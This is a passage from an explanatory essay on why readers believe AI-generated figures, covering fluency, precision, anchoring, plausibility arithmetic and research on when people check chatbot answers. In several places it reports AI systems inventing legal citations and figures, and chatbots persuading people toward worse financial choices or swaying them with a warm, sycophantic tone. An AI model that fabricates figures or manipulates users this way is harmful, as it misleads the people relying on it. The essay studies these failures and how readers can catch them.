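The AI experiments separate only some of these cues. Steyvers and colleagues isolated length, and Liao and Sundar isolated conversational style as a whole. Palod and colleagues compared types of explanation that also differ in length and wording, so any of these differences could explain their results. None of these studies tested headings, bullet points or bold type on their own, although chatbots use them often. Precise numbers are another cue, and they can make a claim convincing even in clumsy prose.

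### Warnings and expressed doubt

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes, but research on repetition gives little reason to expect it to help much. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies that warned participants beforehand that some statements might be false and studies that did not. The warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment was no more effective. A general notice applies equally to every sentence, so it gives readers no reason to doubt one more than another.

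Signals about a particular claim can have a stronger influence. When a statement came with a qualifier such as "it is unlikely that", the illusory truth effect reversed (g = −0.57), so people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Telling people afterwards that a statement was false produced a larger reversal (g = −1.12). Labels made no reliable difference on average (g = 0.04), but their wording may matter. In earlier research that Ye and colleagues cite, marking an item as disputed by fact-checkers had little impact, while marking it as false eliminated the illusory truth effect. The three estimates are rough because each rests on only five to seven results.

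In those experiments, the researchers knew which statements were false, but a chatbot has to estimate where doubt is warranted. If it hedges every sentence, the hedges are no more informative than the standing notice. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether a model's internal confidence could guide the wording by varying the type of explanation people saw. For all three models, when the type of explanation matched the model's confidence, people's own confidence came closer to the model's real accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

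This is the most encouraging result in the section, because it improved people's ability to find the errors as well as their general level of trust. In an older study by Zhang and colleagues (2020), cited by Palod and colleagues, displaying confidence scores adjusted people's trust but did not improve their decisions. The approach also depends on the model's internal confidence being lower for errors than for correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues applied their matching rule to responses they had already collected, so it still needs to be tested in a working chatbot, where the model will sometimes have high confidence in a wrong answer.

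Instead of waiting for developers to solve this, a reader can ask a chatbot for the best case against its own answer. That gives her something like the two-sided explanation that Palod and colleagues tested. But the objections also come from a language model, and may be just as fluent and wrong as the answer.

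## Judging the number: why plausible figures pass

A reader can also ignore the prose and consider only the number. To find it implausible, she needs a remembered value to compare it with, enough sense of scale to judge whether the difference matters, and a reason to make the comparison.

For many figures, a reader has no remembered value to compare them with. Hardly anyone knows how much a memory technique usually improves recall, so few readers could have compared the 27% that Claude attached to Illingworth's paper with a figure they already knew. Remembered values can also be wrong. People tend to underestimate the populations of Eastern US states and the areas of Western ones, according to Decision Science News' *You probably underestimate the populations of Eastern states*. Someone who does this may reject a true figure and accept one that is too low.

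People lose their sense of scale most easily with long numbers. Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, asked people to recall numbers from news stories. Some remembered the first digit but not the length, and turned 40,108 into 4,000 or 400,000. Kim, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Putting scientific results in perspective*, found that people can also greatly overestimate how well a treatment works when a summary of the results gives the difference between two group averages. Adding confidence intervals can make this worse. Readers can't tell from a difference between averages how much the two groups overlap, and may imagine that almost everyone in one group did better than almost everyone in the other.

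Readers often don't compare a number with anything because they barely register it. In Appelman's experiment with 300 readers, reported in *Numbers in News Articles*, several struggled to recall or recognise the numbers and arithmetic errors in the articles they had read. Readers who thought they had seen numbers rated the content higher, whichever version they had read. This doesn't prove that simply including numbers earns trust, because people who already liked an article may have been more inclined to believe it contained figures. It does suggest that people can give an article credit for its figures without having taken them in.

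### Errors that readers could correct

Readers may miss an error even when they know the correct fact. In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", including those who know that Noah built the Ark. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, the standard example of a semantic illusion.

*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) recounts the original results. Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable and checked that they knew the facts, but participants still fell for 52.3% of the distorted questions. According to a table of such studies by Buttner (2002), that figure rests on only four questions, each shown on a screen for five seconds. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements that began with the wrong name and asked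 whether they were true, the rate fell to 26.5%. Replacing Moses with Nixon eliminated the illusion.

*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes evidence from Reder and Kusbit (1991) against three explanations for why people answer the question despite its error. The first is that people notice the mistake and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Overlooking Moses on purpose should take extra effort, but participants answered faster and made fewer errors when told to ignore such distortions than when told to report them. The second is that people skip the wrong word, but if anything, they spent longer reading it when they missed the error than when they caught it. The third is that people have trouble recalling the correct facts. Participants who studied those facts just before the test answered faster but caught no more of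 the errors.

The explanation that survived is partial matching. A reader compares the question's terms with what she remembers about the Ark and accepts a term if the overlap is large enough. Moses and Noah both appear in the Old Testament, and both received commands from God involving water, so she accepts Moses. She rejects Nixon because he shares almost nothing with Noah. *The Moses illusion* quotes a two-stage version of this account, in which the reader inspects a term carefully only if a quick comparison flags a possible mismatch. A wrong detail that is close enough to the right one never triggers the inspection. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, most people accepted a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon, although they knew he was a jazz musician.

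This tolerance is usually useful. People rarely come across a fact in the exact words they learned it in, so if they accepted only perfect matches with memory, they would reject most true sentences too.

Paying more attention may do little to help people find errors. Kamas and colleagues had students study sentences such as "NOAH took two animals of each kind into the ark" before the test. Some sentences had the name in capitals, some had the answer ("TWO"), and some had neither. Students later missed 24% of the errors when they had studied the name in capitals, 29% with no capitals and 33% with the answer in capitals. But those who had seen the name in capitals also rejected slightly more of the sound questions. They scored 0.90 at telling sound questions from distorted ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.89 and 0.87 for the others, and these scores did not differ reliably.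 The capitals seem to have made the students more suspicious without making them better at finding the errors.

Money also helps little. Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four multiple-choice experiments with 914 people, in which one option was always that the question had no answer. In the first two, participants fell for about half the distorted questions. In the second, they still fell for 52% of those whose correct detail they could supply when tested afterwards. In the third and fourth, students gained money for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one. With 30 cents at stake per question, they fell for 7.8 of 20 distorted questions on average, compared with 8.9 when nothing was at stake. The effect was reliable in the third experiment and in the combined data, but not in the fourth alone. The students mostly chose "don't know" more often, so the number of correct answers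 did not rise. The researchers paid about €4 for each case in which the incentive kept a student from falling for a distorted question.

The examples in these papers swap a person or an object, not a quantity, so applying them to figures is an extrapolation. But a number can also partially match what a reader remembers, through its unit, first digits or rough size. Someone who vaguely remembers that about a third of adults do something would probably accept 27% or 38%, but not 3%. If the figure is a large total, the reader's memory of it may be off by a factor of ten, as it was for some of Nguyen and colleagues' participants, so even a very wrong figure could pass.

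A 2017 experiment cited by Speckmann and Unkelbach found that expertise reduces the Moses illusion, which may help specialists notice errors when they read about their own field.

### Precise figures

People may also trust a figure because it is precise. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer showed volunteers answers such as "2,611 miles" and "2,600 miles". The volunteers judged whoever gave more digits to be more confident, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. In a second study, 163 people guessed the prices of items after hearing an audience suggest figures such as $60 or $63. When they chose advisers for later rounds, they preferred the audience members who had been more precise. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that such choices depend on how confident an adviser seems, which a charlatan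 can fake.

This preference has some basis when the adviser is human. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates that people made under uncertainty and found that the more precise ones tended to be more accurate. Precision also helped predict accuracy beyond what people's own confidence ratings did. A person who knows only roughly how far away a city is will usually say "about 2,600 miles". A language model can write "2,611" with no better grounds than it has for "2,600", so a reader who judges its figures by their precision may be misled.

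Zhang and Schwarz (2013) explain the effect of precision through the norms of conversation. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker is only as exact as her knowledge warrants. In their earlier experiments, precision stopped influencing people once they had reason to doubt the speaker's expertise, honesty or willingness to cooperate. In *Context, precision, and social perception*, listeners compared speakers who said "forty-nine minutes", "fifty minutes" or "about fifty minutes". Both the wording and the conversational setting affected their impressions of the speaker's status and friendliness.

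These studies used human speakers and quantities such as miles, dollars and minutes, so they do not show directly that readers of an AI summary find "27%" more convincing than "about a quarter". If the conversational account is right, the extra digits should persuade mainly readers who consider the chatbot a competent source.

People can doubt a true figure because it looks too round. Nguyen and colleagues retell the story of a survey team that measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet and reported 29,002, so that people would not think the team had rounded the height.

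Exact numbers are also harder to remember than round ones. In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment, 1,047 people read three short news items with two key numbers each. Half saw exact numbers, such as 41,282 applicants, and the others saw them rounded to one leading digit, such as 40,000. When the researchers asked for the numbers, they counted any answer within 10% of the exact value as correct, even for people who had seen only the rounded one. The exact group got 49% right and the round group got 68%. The gap widened when people had to calculate with the numbers they remembered, for example to estimate the share of applicants admitted. In the exact group, 27% of these estimates were close enough, compared with 60% in the round group.

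The researchers chose numbers that stayed within 10% of the original when rounded, so the result doesn't justify rounding 14,900 to 10,000. But it means that readers who want to remember a figure well enough to check the next one against it should round it themselves.

### Anchoring by a number one distrusts

A figure can influence a reader's estimate even when she doesn't believe it, an effect called anchoring. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Participants could see that the wheel's number had nothing to do with the question, but those who saw it stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 gave 45%.

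Precise anchors seem to influence estimates more than round ones. Zhang and Schwarz cite a 2008 study by Janiszewski and Uy that found this, and argue that here too the extra influence should depend on trust in whoever supplies the number. Readers who doubt a chatbot may therefore be no more influenced by "27%" than by "about a quarter". The wheel-of-fortune experiment suggests that the number would still have some influence on them.

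Suppose a reader finds Claude's claim exaggerated and settles on 15% as more realistic. Despite her scepticism, she has based her estimate on Claude's figure, and she now believes in an improvement that nobody measured. Writing down her own estimate first could help, but that is difficult when the summary opens with the number.

### Charts, formulas and brain images

The evidence that scientific-looking additions, such as charts and formulas, give claims unearned credibility is weaker than the evidence on precision. In 2014, Tal and Wansink reported that people believed more strongly in a drug when the description of its effects included an apparently trivial chart. They claimed a similar effect for formulas, and explained that people associate both with science.

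Dragicevic and Jansen ran four replications on two online platforms to test a different explanation, that the chart helped people see how well the drug worked. Aviz's *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, which summarises the work, concludes that the chart seems to have improved understanding. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a database of replications, lists theirs as the only attempt to repeat the original study and classes it as failed. The replications concerned charts, so the claim about formulas still rests on the original study.

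Brain images have a similar history. An influential study by McCabe and Castel suggested that people find an article about the brain more credible when it includes a brain image. According to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*, Robert Michael and colleagues found no sign of an effect when they first tried to repeat the study, with 197 people online.

A reader has little reason to distrust a number more because a chart accompanies it. If the chart shows the individual values or the size of the groups, it may give her more to check than the sentence stating the number does. Charts can still mislead, though, and a chatbot can draw one from invented data.

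### Restating a figure in familiar terms

A writer can supply a reference value that readers lack. Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016), in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, call such additions perspectives, which are short sentences that restate a measurement as a ratio, a rank or a different unit. Microsoft, where Goldstein and Hofman worked, gives the example of a report that Americans own almost 300 million firearms. The researchers added that this is about one for every person in the country.

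Barrio and colleagues had online participants write perspectives for numbers from news articles. In three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 people, they then compared readers who saw the perspectives with readers who did not. The perspectives substantially improved people's recall of measurements they had read and their estimates of ones they had not, and also made people better at detecting errors the researchers had introduced into the measurements. Of the experiments in this section, the error-detection test comes closest to what a reader of an AI summary has to do.

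Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018), in *To Put That in Perspective*, tested different ways of restating the areas and populations of countries. People who saw these comparisons still understood the numbers better up to six weeks later. Familiarity mattered more than accuracy. Americans grasped the area of Pakistan more easily as roughly twice California than as five times Georgia, although the second comparison is more accurate.

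*Improving Comprehension of Measurements Using Concrete Re-expression Strategies* (Hullman, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes tools they built to compare measurements with familiar objects, such as 7,700 pounds with the weight of a car. Users found the tools helpful, but Nguyen and colleagues report that the comparisons did not reliably make people's estimates more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the comparisons themselves may take effort to interpret.

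The simplest way to put a large number in perspective is to convert it to an amount per person. *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023) converts $330 billion to about $1,000 for each person in the United States, and a $100 million cut to the military budget to about 30 cents. Participants played newspaper editors and chose between this rule and two more elaborate methods. The rule did about as well as a system that searched Wikipedia for comparisons suited to the article. The study measured preference rather than understanding, but the result is encouraging because readers can apply the rule with only a calculator.

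A comparison that puts a figure in perspective doesn't show where the figure came from, and it probably makes false figures easier to remember as well as true ones. If an AI summary provides the comparison, the reader should redo the division behind it, because the model may have got that wrong too.

### A plausibility check, worked through

Suppose an AI summary states that Americans spend 2 trillion hours a year watching short videos. This number and the other totals for short videos below are invented. Few people have any feeling for 2 trillion hours, so the reader first divides by the population. Cao and colleagues use 325 million, which is close enough for this purpose:

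2,000,000,000,000 hours ÷ 325,000,000 people ≈ 6,150 hours per person per year

She still can't judge 6,150 hours, so she divides by the days in a year:

6,150 hours ÷ 365 days ≈ 17 hours per person per day

She can now compare the figure with a finding, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, that Americans averaged nearly 8 hours of media a day between 2016 and 2018, including television, social media apps and web browsing. The claimed figure for short videos alone is more than twice that. Someone who sleeps seven hours a night would have to watch them during every waking minute. Habits have changed since 2018, but not by enough to make the figure plausible.

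She can also work backwards to find the largest total she would accept. Eight hours a day for 325 million people comes to about 950 billion hours a year. Any claim above that should make her suspicious, though a lower one may still be wrong.

Now suppose the true total is 100 billion hours, but the figure in the summary is 200 billion. The table shows the same check for all three totals.

| Total hours a year | Per person per year | Per person per day | Result |
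|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion (false) | 6,150 hours | 17 hours | Fails |
| 200 billion (false) | 615 hours | 1 hour 41 minutes | Passes |
| 100 billion (true in this example) | 308 hours | 51 minutes | Passes |

The summary doubles the true total, but the reader can't detect the error from the arithmetic. Both results fit within 8 hours of media a day, and she probably knows people who watch for 50 minutes and others who watch for two hours. To tell which result is right, she would need a good estimate of the average time Americans spend on short videos, which would make the summary mostly unnecessary.

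Estimation is good at catching slips such as an extra zero, a million in place of a billion, or a monthly figure labelled as yearly. A language model can make those mistakes, but when it guesses, it tends to give a figure of a reasonable size, just as a model that doesn't know a birthday still gives a date that exists. Suppose 5% of the figures a reader checks are false and every true one passes. If she catches half of the false figures, about 2.6% of those that pass are still false. If most of the false figures are plausible guesses and she catches only a tenth of them, the share is about 4.5%, close to the original 5%.

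The check did not help with Illingworth's figure, because a percentage gives the reader no total to divide. She could work out that, if people normally remember ten words from a list, a 27% improvement means remembering almost three more. That sounds plausible, so she would still have to open the paper.

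## Deciding whether to check

A false figure can pass a plausibility test, so a reader who has done the arithmetic still has to decide whether to look the figure up, and often doesn't think to. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on AI advice, cites evidence that people seldom question whether a cooperative speaker is right unless something prompts them to.

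Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A reader can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without checking. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, and few measured doubt or checking. People who accept a wrong answer in an experiment may not have checked it, or may have checked and missed the error.

### A rule for when to check

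Let p be the chance that a figure is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss from acting on the wrong figure, and c the cost of the check. A reader who doesn't check expects to lose p × L. If she checks, she pays c and still loses L whenever the figure is wrong and the check misses it, so she expects to lose c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is therefore worth it when

p × d × L > c

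An employer and a train passenger both read that lunchtime walks cut sick leave by 40%, a claim invented for this example. The employer is about to spend $20,000 on a walking programme, which will be wasted if the claim is false. The passenger risks only mild embarrassment, valued here at $1, if she repeats it to a friend. Both value their time at $30 an hour. To check the claim, the employer would spend ten minutes reading related sources, at a cost of $5, and the passenger would spend two minutes finding the、original source, at a cost of $1.

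| | Employer | Train passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a check finds it (d) | 80% | 80% |
| Loss from acting on it (L) | $20,000 | $1 |
| Expected saving (p × d × L) | $1,600 | $0.08 |
| Cost of checking (c) | $5 | $1 |
| Worth checking? | Yes | No |

The exact value of p hardly matters in either case. The employer should check even if she thinks only one such figure in 3,000 is wrong. The passenger shouldn't check even if she is nearly sure that the figure is false, because checking could save her at most 80 cents.

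The rule leaves out one risk, which is that a check can lead someone to reject a true figure, for example because she misreads a table or finds an outdated page. If this happens to a true figure with probability f and costs her M, checking is worth it only when

p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × M > c

Most figures are true, so even a small f can matter. Suppose 5% of figures are wrong, and a check catches 80% of those but also discredits 5% of the true ones. If accepting a wrong figure and rejecting a true one are equally harmful, each causing a loss of L, the check prevents an average loss of 0.04 × L per figure but causes one of 0.0475 × L. It does slightly more harm than good, even if it takes no time.

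Some people already weigh the stakes. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT. About one in nine of those who used it said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported 70–80% trust when the information has to be correct. Strictly speaking, this confuses L with p, since ChatGPT doesn't become more accurate when mistakes don't matter. But it leads to sensible behaviour, because this person will check more when more depends on the answer.

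### The case for not checking

Under this rule, most figures that most people read are not worth checking. If 5% of figures are wrong, a check finds 80% of the errors, and the two minutes it takes are worth $1, checking pays only when acting on an error would cost more than $25. Few of the numbers someone sees in a day could cost her that much, and checking them all would leave her little time to use them.

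This defence covers only her own losses. If she posts the figure to a thousand followers, L should include their potential losses too, and she may not think to do that. Now suppose a thousand people like the train passenger read the same claim. Checking would cost each of them $1 and save 8 cents, so each is right not to check. But a single $1 check would save $80 if the result reached all of them. Nobody has a selfish reason to do it, so a volunteer who checks the figure and posts the result under the text is unusually valuable.

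A reader who never checks also can't learn p. She may believe that her chatbot is nearly always right because she has never found an error, but she wouldn't find errors without checking, even if there were many. Occasional spot checks help, but it takes a fair number of them, because a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten still has a 12% chance of getting twenty answers in a row right.

Low stakes can't explain why some people with a lot to lose also don't check. Courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI system had invented. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, and can lose a client or their reputation by not doing so. Blanchard and colleagues report that one public database listed 1,434 cases of AI fabrications in legal proceedings by May 2026. This total can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many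 lawyers checked and caught the error in time.

### Following right and wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments, with 1,372 participants, that tested how people respond when a chatbot is sometimes wrong. Participants solved seven reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers, such as the bat-and-ball problem. Those with access to a chatbot could consult it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short, confident explanation.

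In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. People with access opened it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without access (77% versus 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 79.8% is too high as a measure of the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach unaided, so some participants who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. People also chose when to consult it, and may have done so mainly when they were stuck. The final scores give a fairer comparison. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, so the wrong advice lowered their scores by about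 14 percentage points.

These scores also support the case for trusting the chatbot. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the problems, a little more than people who worked alone. If they kept following its advice at the same rate, having it would raise their scores as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, but they add that deferring to a statistically better system can be sensible.

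Checking these answers would have taken a few seconds and caught the error every time, however. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which is too much. Participants who skipped this check departed from the rule unless they cared very little about being right, and the first experiment paid them nothing extra for a correct answer. The second experiment made thinking harder by giving some people only 30 seconds per problem, but they followed wrong answers about as often as people with no limit (72% against 75%).

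### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People who know they don't know something have a reason to look it up. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice removes that reason. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online so that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get the questions wrong, which it almost always did.

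In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% with it.

In the other three experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the average shares of the six questions.

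| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined: without AI / with AI | Correct: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: participants also rated their confidence | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes at every question | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4: AI answer appeared automatically | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
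| | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

In the third experiment, putting money at stake cut requests for AI advice from 5.3 to 4.5 of the six questions, and people with the AI declined to answer more often and got more answers right. But they still declined far less often than people without it, and lost more money as a result. With money at stake, they got 16% of questions right and 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent for people without the AI.

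People were less accurate with the AI but more confident. In the second experiment, those playing with nothing at stake rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's willingness to answer can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. That follows only if the participants knew how unreliable it was. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, and most people are used to chatbots being much more accurate than this. Someone who believes that the AI is right 80% of the time expects to gain 6 cents by repeating its answer and nothing by declining. She will also abandon her own correct memory when the AI contradicts it, which may be why the AI lowered the number of right answers as well as raising the number of wrong ones. On this reading, people applied the rule reasonably well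 but with far too low a value of p, because they did not recognise a kind of question that language models answer badly.

The design limits how far the result applies to ordinary use. Newer models that the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest question, and nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually correct. The questions were film trivia, with a few cents at stake. The researchers also did not record whether anyone looked for the answer elsewhere, so the experiments measured willingness to answer rather than checking.

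### Who checks

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to search Google or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

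Of the 199 people, 82 consulted pages other than AI tools on all six questions, 63 on none, and 54 on only some. Most people seem to have followed a fixed habit rather than deciding on each question whether to check.

Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of who opened such pages, and people who trusted chatbots more checked less. However, the researchers measured trust after the task. Someone who had just caught the chatbot making two errors would probably report less trust, so part of the link may exist because checking lowered trust. People were also more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

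People were as likely to check the chatbot's answer when it was right as when it was wrong. This is what one would expect if errors don't show in the text.

A fixed habit isn't necessarily a mistake here. The stakes were 10 pence for every question, and each search took about the same effort, so under the rule participants had little reason to treat the questions differently. Because the stakes never varied, the experiment can't show whether people check more when more depends on the answer. Money alone would not have justified any of the checking. Even with half the answers wrong, a perfect check was worth 5 pence on average, while the participants' pay of £12.50 an hour valued a minute at about 21 pence. The 82 consistent checkers must have had other motives, such as curiosity or a wish to do the job properly, and they also knew that the extension was logging them.

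People who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate. In the terms of the rule, d was low, largely because Yazan and colleagues chose questions that chatbots find difficult, and web pages tended to disagree on the answers. For example, the researchers count Colombia as second to Brazil in plant diversity, but a Wikipedia list puts Venezuela ahead of Colombia. A check should work much better on a figure that comes from one identifiable paper.

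People who consulted other AI tools got more answers right, and the researchers suggest this as an efficient way to check, but the evidence is thin. These people were more accurate in general, but they were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI tools than they usually did. Perhaps they were just better at finding answers. A second chatbot may also repeat the first one's mistake if both rely on the same pages.

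Half the participants in the experiment got a warm version of the chatbot, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth did not make people less likely to check. But when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that they agreed with it were roughly twice as high as with the neutral version, although the estimate is imprecise and the effect was not reliable across all answers. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's tone when they explained how they had decided. Yazan and colleagues suspect that when the chatbot and another source disagree, a warm tone sways people towards the chatbot without their noticing.

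### What people say about checking

After the task, participants described in their own words how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Only 33 said they always checked, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, and 51 did not mention checking. But the logs show that 82 people checked every answer outside AI tools and only 54 checked some of them. People apparently described themselves as more selective about checking than they were. The comparison is rough because the question was open-ended and didn't ask how often they had checked.

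Workplace surveys cited by Ryser and colleagues suggest that people check less often at work than in this experiment. In a global study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on AI too much. In a poll by the consultancy EY, fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-written content. The Melbourne study deserves more weight because a university took part, though KPMG sells advice on AI.

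These percentages don't measure how often answers go unchecked. The 66% may include both employees who skip the check once a month and employees who never check. If people overstate how often they check, the true level of checking is lower still. Yazan and colleagues probably erred in the other direction, since they put a search button next to every answer and logged what people did.

People who know that chatbots make things up don't always check what they say. In a survey by Ryser and colleagues, 82% of ChatGPT users had heard of hallucinations and about two-thirds had encountered one. Nearly half said such experiences hadn't changed their trust.

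### Opinions of AI advice and its influence

People's opinions of AI advice do not always predict how much it influences them. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis in which people generally preferred human advice when they had to act on it, but considered AI advice just as valid when they only had to evaluate it. They were also more open to AI when little was at stake, which is consistent with the rule.

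Yet an AI adviser can have more influence than a human one, even when it is wrong. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers paid to persuade had significantly less influence. According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), the chatbot influenced participants just as much when they were told it belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice. These participants had a specific reason to doubt the advice and could have checked it by comparing the funds themselves.

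People can also rate AI advice more highly than human advice without being more influenced by it. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people rated chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, and also as more sycophantic. But their donations to charity did not depend on whether they had talked to a chatbot, a human or nobody. A donation is partly a matter of values, so there was no wrong answer for participants to catch, and the result is weak evidence about whether people check facts.

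Trust did predict behaviour in the experiments by Yazan and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave, where more trusting participants followed more of the chatbot's wrong answers. This is compatible with the finding that chatbots can sway people more than human advisers do, because an adviser can strongly influence people on average and still have more influence on those who trust it.

### Pay, warnings and thinking first

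An intervention can reduce overreliance by helping people spot wrong answers or by making them reject more answers of every kind. The second is much less useful. Suppose a chatbot gives a reader 100 answers, 5 of them wrong, and a warning makes her reject an extra 20 at random. On average, she avoids one wrong answer and rejects 19 right ones. If she looks up all 20 instead, at two minutes each, she spends 40 minutes to find one error.

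Yazan and colleagues found something similar in real data. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones, and they were slightly less accurate overall. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong in that study. With a more reliable chatbot, the same suspicion would lower their accuracy further.

The most successful intervention combined money with feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each question they got right, and learned immediately whether they had answered correctly. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%), so they became more discerning as well as more sceptical. But they still accepted most of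 the wrong answers, and solved only 46% of problems when the chatbot was set to give wrong answers, compared with 64% without the chatbot.

It isn't clear whether the pay or the feedback caused the improvement, because the same people got both. Pay alone had little effect in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, which suggests that the feedback mattered. Feedback is also harder to reproduce outside an experiment, because people who read AI summaries aren't told right away when they have accepted a false figure.

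General disclaimers are easy to add but achieve little. In a randomised trial that Blanchard and colleagues review, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as readily as students who did not. In another study, a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims written by AI.

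Stronger measures can change behaviour without improving judgement. In an experiment the review also covers, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three of them on 400 people solving logic problems or estimating quantities from pictures. The measures were a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but people generally got no better at deciding when to rely on the AI, and some became more confident after deciding badly.

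Designers can also make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by asking them to give their own first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such measures on decisions about nutrition and found that they can reduce overreliance. These measures should help most when the reader knows something relevant. Someone who has written down the colour of a football shirt from memory will at least notice if the AI contradicts her, but she can't write down how much poetry improves memory if she doesn't know. The extra step also takes time whether the AI is right or wrong.

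Telling people where a particular system tends to fail may be more useful. According to the review, such descriptions helped people find errors in three different tasks. They give the reader a separate value of p for each type of claim, which the participants in the film experiments lacked. A reader who is told that the model is unreliable on visual details, or on percentages from specialist papers, would know which answers to check. However, none of the studies in the review compared different types of content within one experiment, so it is unknown whether readers would check a number more closely than the sentence around it.

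Links to sources lower c by making checking easier. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that links are among the more reliable ways to reduce people's acceptance of wrong answers, whereas explanations without sources can increase their acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But a link only helps readers who open it. Yazan and colleagues instructed their chatbot to provide links with its answers, and only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited were pages it had linked to.

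## Checking: opening the sources and tracing the figure

Browsing records suggest that few people open the links under an AI summary.

### How often people open a cited source

Researchers at Pew logged the browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that these adults made 68,879 different Google searches that month, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. They clicked a source in the overview on only about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview, and they stopped browsing more often (26% against 16%).

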